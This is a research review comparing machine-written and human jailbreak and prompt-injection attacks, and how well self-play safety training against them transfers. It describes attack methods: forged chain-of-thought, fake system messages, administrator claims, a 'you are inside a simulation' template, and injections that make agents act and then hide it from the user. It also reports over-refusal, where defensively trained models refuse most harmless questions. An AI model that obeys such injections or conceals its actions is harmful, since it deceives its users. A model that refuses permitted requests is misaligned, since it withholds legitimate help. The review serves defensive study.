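The most convincing evidence that the gains did not come from exploiting the judge's mistakes is an experiment with a different training judge. Qwen3Guard replaced WildGuard as the judge for training Qwen 7B, and WildGuard then scored the trained model. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, this model should have scored worse than the one trained with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 measures. On the WildJailbreak static test, its attack success rate per prompt was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the WildGuard-trained model.

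They also point out that other judges scored the adaptive attacks, where the gains were real but uneven. Finally, they argue that the model improved on every test that uses fixed labels instead of a guard model's verdict. Their own results contradict this on StrongREJECT, where the share of harmful requests that Llama refused fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

Together, these results are good evidence that the defender didn't merely learn one judge's quirks, but they can't rule out mistakes that the judges share. If two classifiers miss the same kind of harmful answer, they would both classify a defender that gives such answers as safe.

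### Winning by refusing

A defender rewarded only for avoiding harm can win by refusing everything. LLM-LAT is an extreme example of over-refusal. It uses latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal calculations during training instead of writing attacks as text. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the original Llama answered 92.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 0.4% after latent adversarial training and 94.8% after self-play.

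The damage was smaller but still severe on Qwen 7B, where the share of harmless questions answered fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. A third defence, CircuitBreaker, preserved the model's abilities but barely made it safer. On one static test, the jailbreak success rate per prompt fell from 30.3% to 29.7%.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a defender that refuses everything can satisfy Liu and colleagues' theorem. They add that an ideal defender, which refuses only malicious prompts, would score the same at equilibrium. The two differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so the rewards don't steer training toward the useful one.

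This is a sound criticism of the theorem, but it applies less to Self-RedTeam itself, which penalises refusals of harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues also fill half of each defender batch with harmless requests and give helpfulness and safety equal weight. Tava mixed harmless requests into the defender's training, and the defender refused at most two more of the 56 harmless test prompts. GPT-Red's opponents have to finish their original task.

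It is less clear whether Self-RedTeam's remedy fully works. Liu and colleagues found that training made Self-RedTeam's Qwen models slightly better on the over-refusal test, but La Malfa and colleagues reran the test and found that training made them slightly worse. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that each model answered.

| Model | Liu and colleagues: original | Liu and colleagues: after self-play | La Malfa and colleagues: original | La Malfa and colleagues: after self-play |
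|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87.2 | 89.0 | 96.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.6 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 96.8 |

The two teams' results for the original 3B model, which neither had trained, differ by almost nine points. That gap is several times larger than any change they attribute to self-play, so the safest conclusion is that self-play had little effect on how these models handled plain harmless questions.

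Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks are a harder test. In Liu and colleagues' results, the share of these prompts answered fell most for the Llama model whose safety behaviour had been removed, from 99.2% before self-play to 80.6% afterwards. That model had to learn to refuse almost from scratch, and apparently learned to refuse some prompts because of how they looked.

### Good only against each other

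In self-play, an attacker and a defender that train only against each other may become very good at countering each other's tactics. Their rewards would be high, but would not show how well either model would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when the attacker and defender share weights. For a prompt x and an answer y with score r, they write the combined update from both roles as

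$$r(x,y)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]$$

Each ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make a piece of text more likely. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. When a jailbreak succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the harmful answer less likely and the attack more likely. La Malfa and colleagues claim that these two effects conflict and that the model settles into a compromise, where the attacker avoids prompts that the defender can handle but doesn't find stronger ones.

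The formula doesn't show that sharing weights is a problem. Two separate models would get the same training signals, since an attacker should learn to write fewer of the attacks that fail. Sharing weights does harm only if learning one role disturbs the other, and giving each role different instructions may prevent that. Wang and colleagues, who built Safety Self-Play, see the shared weights as a strength, because the opposing objectives are meant to produce a model that is both creative in attack and robust in defence.

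A later paper, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), measured the conflict. When the two roles shared weights, the alignment between their updates averaged −0.0083, apparently on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When each role had its own weights, there was no significant conflict. The conflict on shared weights is too consistent to be chance, but the updates are still nearly unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two roles block each other's progress. Small conflicts could still add up over a long run.

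La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that training one role can't change the other. The largest adapter they used adds about 2% to the size of the 14B model.

They tested the trained players in cross-play, where each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. Each attacker wrote one jailbreak for each of 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender had given substantial harmful help. They also ran both attackers against the original Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

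| Attacker | Size | Against original Qwen | Against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (shared weights) | 3B | 18 | 6 |
| Self-RedTeam (shared weights) | 7B | 9 | 6 |
| Anchored Bipolicy (separate adapters) | 3B | 35 | 17 |
| Anchored Bipolicy (separate adapters) | 7B | 24 | 18 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weights defender is "markedly more permissive", but the attackers weren't equally strong, so the last column reflects both the attacker's strength and the defender's weakness. The column for the original model helps to separate the two, if each attacker faced the original model of its own size. At 3B, the Self-RedTeam defender cut its opponent's success by about half (from 35 to 17), while the defender with its own adapter cut its opponent's by two thirds (from 18 to 6). At 7B, the reductions were a quarter and a third. The separately trained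 defender may be somewhat better, but most of the gap comes from the Self-RedTeam defender facing a stronger attacker. With 100 requests per match, the 7B reductions could also be chance.

A stronger attacker is still an important result, since it is expected if the shared-weights criticism is right, but it didn't always lead to a stronger defender. On static tests of how the models handled harmful requests, the 3B defender with its own adapter beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures. At 7B the two were about even, and at 14B Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven. Larger models may have more room to learn both roles. Training with separate adapters also sometimes became unstable, and the model produced nonsense, such as an endless row of exclamation marks.

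Cross-play is a useful check because neither defender has trained against the attacker it is tested against. But both attackers come from the same family of models and rewrite requests in much the same way, so each defender has already trained against a similar attacker.

*Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, a study outside safety, shows what can happen when a model is tested on problems less like the ones it trained on. One model alternated between putting bugs into programs and fixing them, and it got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing real ones. The automated tests used as the judge could check whether a repair worked, but not whether the bug resembled one a programmer would make. Training can therefore drift away from the real problem even when the judge scores each round correctly. The study addressed this by anchoring the self-play to keep the bugs realistic,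 and recorded human attacks might serve a similar purpose for jailbreaks.

Players can also forget how to beat opponents they no longer meet. In other uses of self-play, the usual remedy is to keep old versions of each player and train against a mixture of them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this wastes time on opponents that are far too weak or too strong, and describes a version that picks harder opponents more often. Safety Self-Play applies a similar idea to individual prompts by replaying past failures. Training against old opponents protects against forgetting but can't prepare a defender for attacks that none of them used.

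### What happened in Go

The board game Go is the best-known case of self-play producing a very strong player that a weak opponent could still beat. The strongest Go programs learned mainly by playing against themselves and became much better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of one of these programs, KataGo.

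The adversary beat KataGo in most of their games, even though amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It won by steering the game towards positions with a ring of connected stones, which KataGo misjudged so badly that it let the adversary capture the whole ring. People then learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair the weakness by, among other defences, training KataGo further on games against adversaries. This helped against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat it.

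KataGo saw too few of those strange ring positions during self-play because good Go players have little reason to create them. An attacker model that has converged on fictional framings would leave similar gaps in the defender's training. People were also able to copy the winning method against KataGo, so an attack that takes a great deal of computing power to discover may take very little skill to reuse.

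The failed repairs are more worrying for adversarial training than the first result. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an opponent that, like GPT-Red, was trained specifically to find failures, and KataGo still had weaknesses that a new adversary could exploit. The first result could be explained by KataGo's original practice, which was against an opponent that was trying to play well.

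In some respects, a language model is easier to defend than KataGo. A Go program has to make a move even in a position it can't evaluate reliably, while a language model can refuse a suspicious request or ask a person to confirm an action. The Go adversaries could also train for as long as needed against a fixed copy of KataGo. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot may lose their account partway through, or find that the developer has updated the model.

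In other respects, the language model's job is harder than a Go program's. The rules of Go determine who won, so neither player can gain by fooling a judge. A Go opponent also has at most a few hundred possible moves each turn, whereas a person attacking a chatbot can type anything.

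## Machine-written attacks compared with recorded human attacks

Training on machine-written attacks can protect a model against human attackers in only two ways. The machine may write some of the same attacks that people write, so the model has already been trained on them. Or the two kinds of attack may look different but exploit the same weakness, which the training removes.

Suppose 10% of people's attempts succeed against a model, and 60% of those successes rely on weaknesses that the machine attacker also exploits. If training removes all of those weaknesses, the machine's success rate could fall to zero while the human rate falls only to 4%. The human rate may then rise again, because people who notice that some attacks have stopped working can switch to the ones that still work.

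Researchers need a record of human attacks to measure how much machine-written attacks overlap with them. For prompt injection, OpenAI used a record from a public competition.

### The competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week indirect prompt injection contest, with support from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

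The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used software tools such as email or shopping functions, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker had one place to write. In one example, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

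In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it, so that a user who saw only the final reply would suspect nothing. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

The entrants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. They could also try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging, and they made about four attempts for every submission. However, each attack had to work in a single turn, so they couldn't build up to the harmful action over a long conversation.

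Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the four pilot-round scenarios from these results.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. Its involvement probably didn't affect the ranking much, because Gray Swan hid the models' names from the entrants.

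The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the attempts, submissions and successes, so a defender that resists these attacks has mostly resisted the usual methods of those 50 people.

### Where human and machine attacks overlap

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. The most successful was the fake-reasoning attack, which GPT-Red also learned in training. People used it in 13,878 attempts, and 4.3% worked. It also ranked among the top three strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open models.

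Its lead was small, though. Most strategies, including fake system messages, forged software outputs and claims to be an administrator, succeeded between 3% and 4% of the time. Emotional appeals did worst, at 1.6%. The strategies' exact ranking means little because these averages mix entrants of very different skill and models of very different strength.

Wallace and colleagues publish examples of GPT-Red's attacks that fall into several of the same categories. The examples include forged reasoning, fake system messages, and a fake software error that comes with a harmful "fix". They show that GPT-Red's attacks overlap with human ones, but there are too few to show how much. A better test, which Wallace and colleagues don't report, would be to sort a large sample of GPT-Red's attacks into the same 27 categories and look for the ones it never uses.

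OpenAI credits a third group, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), with finding the fake-reasoning attack independently. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they call their version CoT Forgery and place forged reasoning both in users' prompts and in tool output. In their headline result, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with almost never without the forgery.

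Ye and colleagues' explanation of the attack matters more for transfer than who found it first. They argue that a model identifies the source of a text by how it sounds rather than by its source label. They used probes, which read a model's internal calculations, to measure which source the model seems to assign to a text. In these measurements, injected text looked like the trusted source it imitated. The degree of confusion, measured before the model began its answer, also predicted whether an attack would succeed.

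If this is right, fake reasoning, fake system messages and fake user messages are all versions of one attack. Training that fixed the confusion itself would protect a model against many human attacks that GPT-Red never wrote. But training could instead teach the model only to recognise text that looks like forged reasoning, in which case the other imitations would still work. Running the probes on GPT-5.6 and its predecessors would help show which effect training had, but Wallace and colleagues report no such measurement.

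A single entrant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical injections that told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's controls. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A machine attacker could match the average entrant and still fail to produce a template like this one.

### 84% of scenarios against 13%

OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios internally and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in them. According to OpenAI's blog post, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human entrants succeeded in 13%.

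The result is impressive, and parts of the set-up were fair. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI also seems to have kept GPT-5.1 out of that training, since Wallace and colleagues describe versions up to GPT-5.2 as held out when they replay GPT-Red's attacks on them. Both the tasks and the target model were therefore probably new to GPT-Red.

The 13% is much harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues included 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1 in their published benchmark, with at most nine from any one scenario. Twelve scenarios would account for at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%.

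OpenAI's 13% must therefore cover a different set of scenarios or measure something other than whether *anyone* succeeded. The second explanation seems more likely, because Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. If the 13% is the average success rate of individual human attacks, the comparison is between the attack GPT-Red chose after testing and a typical human attack, rather than the best human attack found for each scenario.

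The results for GPT-5.5, the general model that GPT-Red started from before its attack training, support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write a single attack for each scenario without testing it on the defender, and it did about as well as the humans. It would be much less surprising for an untested first draft to match the average attack from several hundred people competing for money than to match their best work.

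GPT-5.5's results also help to explain GPT-Red's advantage. When Wallace and colleagues let GPT-5.5 test and revise its attacks, its success rate rose significantly, but GPT-Red still did better with the same number of test queries. The gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from at least two things, letting a capable model test its attacks and training it through self-play.

Several other differences make the comparison with people less certain:

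- **Attention.** The entrants could choose among 13 anonymous models and spend their time wherever they liked. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red worked on GPT-5.1 in every scenario.
- **Testing.** People could test their attacks too, so query access alone isn't unfair. But GPT-Red can test far faster than a person, and Wallace and colleagues don't say how many queries it needed to reach 84%, or how much of the extra feedback from its training it had in the rerun.
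- **Rules.** OpenAI used its own copy of the arena, and neither the paper nor the blog post explains whether the agent still had to hide the attack. Against Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attacks that caused the harmful action also passed the rules for the reply. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 53%. Dropping those rules could therefore double or even quadruple the success rate per attempt.
- **Reasoning.** The competition ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. If OpenAI switched it on and replayed the old human attacks, the people would have been aiming at a different target from the one in the test.

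None of this makes it likely that people are the better attackers under these conditions, because a gap of 71 points leaves a lot of room for error. A company that wants thousands of working injections within a week should clearly use something like GPT-Red. But the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

A larger problem for transfer is that an attacker can succeed more often without covering more weaknesses. GPT-Red could break a scenario with forged reasoning while a person broke it with a fake simulation. Both would count as successes, but training on GPT-Red's attack might not protect the model against the person's. To measure coverage, OpenAI would have to list the weaknesses that people exploited and check how many of them GPT-Red also exploited.

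Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The competition couldn't test whether people would find new scenarios, since its designers had already chosen where the attack would go and what it had to achieve. In real life, choosing a weak spot is a large part of an attacker's job.

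The single-turn rule also hid GPT-Red's weakness in back-and-forth conversation, so a contest that allowed long conversations might have produced a smaller gap.

### Replaying human prompt injections on GPT-5.6

A more direct test of transfer is to run human-written attacks on a model that trained against a machine. Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6, using attacks from the competition on agents that call software functions. They describe these attacks as held out from training. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong.

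This is the best evidence so far that the robustness extends beyond GPT-Red's own attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models those attacks had broken, many failed the second time, but for the GPT and Claude models, at least half still worked. If GPT-5.6 were as vulnerable as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, replaying the attacks that broke those models should have produced plenty of successes, so the unreliability of repeated attacks can't easily explain the result.

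It is less clear that the result is due to GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues don't report the same test for GPT-5.5. In the blog post, OpenAI says it did this work partly because its latest models had already saturated common robustness tests, so GPT-5.5 might also have scored close to 100% on the human attacks.

The choice of attacks also matters. The competition's organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and offered to run the full benchmark. If OpenAI used only the data it received, its test left out the attacks that had broken Claude, which were the most dangerous in the collection. The 44 benchmark attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. By contrast, none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

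Wallace and colleagues also tested direct prompt injection with attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game. In their version, a developer's message tells the model to protect a password, and a human-written attack arrives in the user's message. A program checks whether the model has granted access. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on this test, as it did on the five benchmarks of machine-written direct injections. In both cases, other changes between the two models could explain some or all of the improvement. Wallace and colleagues show the Tensor Trust result only in a chart and give no exact figure in the text.

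### Human jailbreaks and what self-play added

Unlike OpenAI's results, the results on small open models compare self-play with ordinary safety training on the same human attacks. These results cover jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on DAN, the set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. DAN is especially useful for comparing human and machine attacks because their other jailbreak tests use mostly or entirely machine-written ones. A program wrote the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak by applying tactics found in real conversations, and HarmBench drew on 15 attack methods, only one of which was a collection of human jailbreaks.

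On Qwen2.5 14B, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate on DAN from 21.7% to 10.6%, with one try per prompt. The comparison model, which trained on fixed prompts without an attacker, did just as well at 10.4%, which weakens the evidence that self-play transfers to human jailbreaks.

The table shows the percentage of DAN prompts that succeeded. The auxiliary data is the set of ordinary requests added to preserve conversational ability.

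| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.7 | 21.7 |
| Fixed prompts, with auxiliary data | 32.8 | 10.4 |
| Self-play, with auxiliary data | 33.0 | 10.6 |
| Fixed prompts, without auxiliary data | 18.6 | 12.2 |
| Self-play, without auxiliary data | 12.7 | 4.0 |

On WildJailbreak, where a machine wrote the jailbreaks, self-play beat fixed prompts by about 13 points on the 14B model. This advantage disappeared on jailbreaks written by people, where self-play added nothing at either model size when the auxiliary data was used. Anyone who looked only at WildJailbreak would have overestimated how much the attacker contributed to real-world safety.

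This result is even less favourable to self-play because the model trained on fixed prompts resisted requests disguised by humans as well as the self-play model did, although its training had apparently included no disguised requests.

Without the auxiliary data, however, self-play did better than fixed prompts at all three model sizes. The rate was 4.0% with self-play and 12.2% with fixed prompts on the 14B model, and 5.8% and 12.4% on the 7B model. An advantage at all three sizes is unlikely to be an accident, so practice against a machine attacker apparently can improve resistance to human jailbreaks.

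Part of this advantage may come from extra caution. The 14B model trained through self-play without the auxiliary data answered 95.5% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 98.3% for the one trained on fixed prompts. Many DAN prompts look suspicious, so a model that refuses more suspicious-looking prompts will do better on them. But this 2.8-point difference doesn't obviously account for the eight-point difference on DAN.

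The auxiliary data may also restore some of the model's earlier tendency to comply with strange prompts. This is only a guess, and it fits the 3B model better than the 14B one. On 3B, the auxiliary data made both self-play and fixed-prompt training much less effective against DAN. On 14B, it made self-play training less effective but fixed-prompt training slightly more effective. Liu and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

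A developer can't just leave out the auxiliary data, because both 14B models became much worse at conversation without it. Self-play without auxiliary data or private reasoning may be a compromise. The 14B model trained this way kept its conversational ability, and DAN attacks succeeded against it 8.2% of the time, slightly less often than against either model trained with the data. On 3B, the attack success rate was 16.8%, about half that of the models trained with the data, but the model answered only 89.2% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. There was no matching version trained on fixed prompts without reasoning, so these figures can't show how much the attacker helped.

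Paulus and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam left the success rate of DAN's human-written attacks against Qwen 7B unchanged at 36.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The two teams agree that self-play makes models more resistant to several machine-written attacks, but disagree about whether it helps against this set of human ones.

Safety training in general seems to transfer to old human jailbreaks, at least in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the extra benefit of training against a learning attacker appears to depend on details that nobody has yet explained. OpenAI may have overcome this with its far larger run, but its published tests don't include the comparison that would show whether it did.

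### What a replay leaves out

All of these tests replay attacks written against other models. This seriously limits what they show about a strong defender, because attacks that break weak models often fail against strong ones. The strong model may be vulnerable to different attacks that the people who wrote the recorded ones never needed to try.

A good score against replayed attacks can overstate a model's robustness. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed all 2,679 human attacks in their benchmark against Claude Opus 4.5, only 2.5% worked, and even that figure was inflated because the benchmark included attacks that had already broken the model. But people who could attack the model directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

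The entrants also kept finding new attacks that worked. For every model, including the strongest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign by the end that the entrants were running out of ideas. Replaying the recorded attacks can't show this, because they include only the ideas people had before the recording stopped.

The recorded attacks are also getting old. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five further rounds of the competition held between the first quarter of 2026 and August. GPT-5.6's perfect score was on attacks from the first round.

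Most importantly, the people who wrote the attacks never saw GPT-5.6's replies. In the competition, an entrant whose injection failed could read the response, work out what had given it away and try again. A replay stops at the first failure, but a determined attacker would keep trying. A live contest allows those further attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one whose organisers paid people to attack defended models directly.

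## Tests against people who adapt their attacks

People attacking a deployed model can revise attacks that fail, so live tests with people are the best evidence on whether robustness to machine-generated attacks carries over to human attacks. These tests can measure whether anyone breaks the model or how long it takes. The time is often more informative, because someone eventually breaks almost every model.

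### Measuring a defence in minutes

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long contractors took to fool a classifier. The classifier was part of a system that continued short stories one sentence at a time, under the single rule that no character could get hurt. It read each proposed sentence and blocked any that introduced an injury. To fool it, a contractor had to write a passage that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. The classifier's job resembles that of the safety filters that companies now place around their models, although these attacks were not jailbreaks or prompt injections.

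The researchers trained four classifiers on the same amount of text, replacing more of the ordinary stories with attacks each time:

- The baseline classifier trained on no attacks.
- The next one added 1,492 attacks that contractors had written by hand.
- Another added 12,514 paraphrases of those attacks, written by the language model GPT-3.
- The last added 4,904 attacks that contractors had written with a software tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

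Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers and could see the score change as they typed. With the tool, they took an average of 13 minutes to beat the baseline and 26 minutes to beat the classifier trained on everything. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The 44-minute estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the increase is too large to attribute to chance. In a larger test with the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which it was, and the time again doubled.

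A static test did not show the difference that adversarial training made. On about 100,000 fresh story snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, each of the four classifiers missed two or three injuries.

The contractors' skill also affected the result. Ziegler and colleagues found that members of their own team, using the same tool, could produce much more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because the team members had different ideas about where to look. The 44-minute figure therefore applies to those contractors, not to attackers in general.

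The attacks used in training came from people or from a machine paraphrasing people, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether machine-invented attacks prepare a model for human ones. The team also tried training a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for passages on which two classifiers disagreed. But the classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless passage. The attacker also kept producing similar examples, an early case of diversity collapse.

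### Machine-written questions and new human attackers

The most direct measurement of transfer comes from a task with no malicious content. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021) studies models that answer questions by picking out a few words from a Wikipedia passage. An attack is a question that a person can answer from the passage but the model gets wrong.

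The researchers started with about 88,000 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to fool earlier models. They trained a language model to write questions, using the ones meant to fool models and a sample of the ordinary ones, and it produced 314,811 more. Some of these came with wrong answers, so the researchers checked them with six question-answering models. If at least five models agreed with the intended answer, they kept the question unchanged. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed on an answer, they labelled the question with that answer. They discarded the rest.

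They then hired crowdworkers to attack four finished models live. A program randomly assigned each worker to one model without revealing which one. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 each time they fooled the model, and could write at most 50 questions. An expert checked every success. The table shows how often workers succeeded, averaged over workers so that a few prolific ones couldn't dominate the result.

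| Training data | Workers | Questions asked | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 33 | 705 | 20.7% |
| Plus human adversarial questions | 40 | 798 | 17.6% |
| Plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 32 | 820 | 8.8% |
| Plus a further 1.5 million machine-written questions | 30 | 769 | 12.3% |

The machine-written questions halved the fooling rate, from 17.6% to 8.8%. The test provides real evidence of transfer because it used new attackers, random assignment, hidden identities and live feedback. It is hard to find an equally clean result in later work on jailbreaks.

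More data from the same kind of generator seems to have made the model easier to fool, raising the rate to 12.3%. That rise could be chance, since there were about 30 workers per model and the rates have no error bars. If the difference is real, replaying old human attacks did not reveal it, as the two models scored within 0.6 points of each other on three static sets of human adversarial questions.

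Unlike a self-play attacker, the question generator in this method stayed fixed while the defender trained. It had also learned from 30,000 human attacks, so it extended a human style to new passages. An attacker that learns only from its own successes may drift away from anything a person would write, and this experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit from self-play. The workers were also fairly casual attackers, who spent about 1.5 to 2 minutes per question.

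### Experienced people against jailbreak defences

Three years later, people did far better against defences built for language models. In Li, Han and colleagues' *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), experienced red teamers tried to jailbreak four defended models through an ordinary chat window. Most of the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

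Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per harmful request and could hold a conversation of any length. A second person started over if the first got only part of what the request asked for, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o did the final check on every success. The researchers also ran six automated attacks against three of the defences. The table gives the percentage of 240 HarmBench requests on which each kind of attacker succeeded.

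| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

RR and Cygnet steer the model away from harmful answers by changing its internal activity, while DERTA works on the text the model produces. Cygnet is closed to outsiders, so its automated results come from an earlier paper by its developers and aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

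Latent adversarial training is the closest of the four defenses to self-play training because it also trains the model against worst-case attacks, though it applies them to the network's internal activations instead of the text. Against this model, the automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0% of the harmful requests, and human attackers succeeded on 75.4%. If the model was as prone to over-refusal as the one Liu and colleagues tested, people reached that rate even though it refused almost anything containing an alarming word.

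The automated tests also ranked the defences wrongly. Cygnet looked stronger than RR against machines, and people broke it more often.

These results don't show that people are better attackers than machines in general. The red teamers could build up to a request over several messages, while each automated attack was limited to one. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison for reasons like this. X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans over several messages, also did well against self-play defences, so the extra messages probably account for part of the gap. The six automated attacks also ran with their default settings, and nobody had tuned them to the defence they were attacking.

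The time figures are less useful than those from the story experiment. Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, but those averages leave out everyone who ran out of time. The results also don't include an undefended model, so they can't show whether any of the defences slowed people down.

### Twelve defences under unrestricted attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, removes the objection about default settings. The team attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work and adjusting it to that defence. They used four kinds of attacker:

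- an algorithm that uses the target's internals to search for harmful text
- a language model trained with reinforcement learning on the target's responses
- a search in which a language model keeps altering the most promising attacks
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition

The machine results in the table seem to be the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded. The team set no fixed limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

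| Defence | How it works | Type of attack | Adaptive machine attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised wording in the prompt | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
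| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Prompt injection | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Second run that checks for injected actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

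Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in a static test of AI agents, and 96% of the time in the same setting once the attacker could adapt. Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%.

People also broke the defences, with 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show which defence was hardest to break. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human entrants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search algorithm succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because it compares the best result from many entrants with that of a single program. Still, testing with the program alone would have missed almost a third of those weaknesses.

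For the three defences trained on attacks, however, the paper's main results come only from automated attackers. The defences fail against an attacker that adapts, so skilled people would probably beat them too, but these results don't include a human success rate.

Attacks on the Circuit Breakers defence succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort. Li and colleagues tested a version of it called RR. On HarmBench requests, six automated attacks with default settings succeeded on 8.3%, people with half-hour sessions on 51.7%, and a machine attacker trained against the defence on 100%. These figures come from two studies with different set-ups, but the order makes sense, because a machine that can learn from a particular defence may well be a stronger attacker than a person with half an hour.

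The team think the three trained defences failed because the attacks they learned from were fixed in advance or too weak. They add that in image classification, meaningful robustness has come only from generating attacks inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did. Self-play does this too, unlike the three defences, so their failure may be weaker evidence against it.

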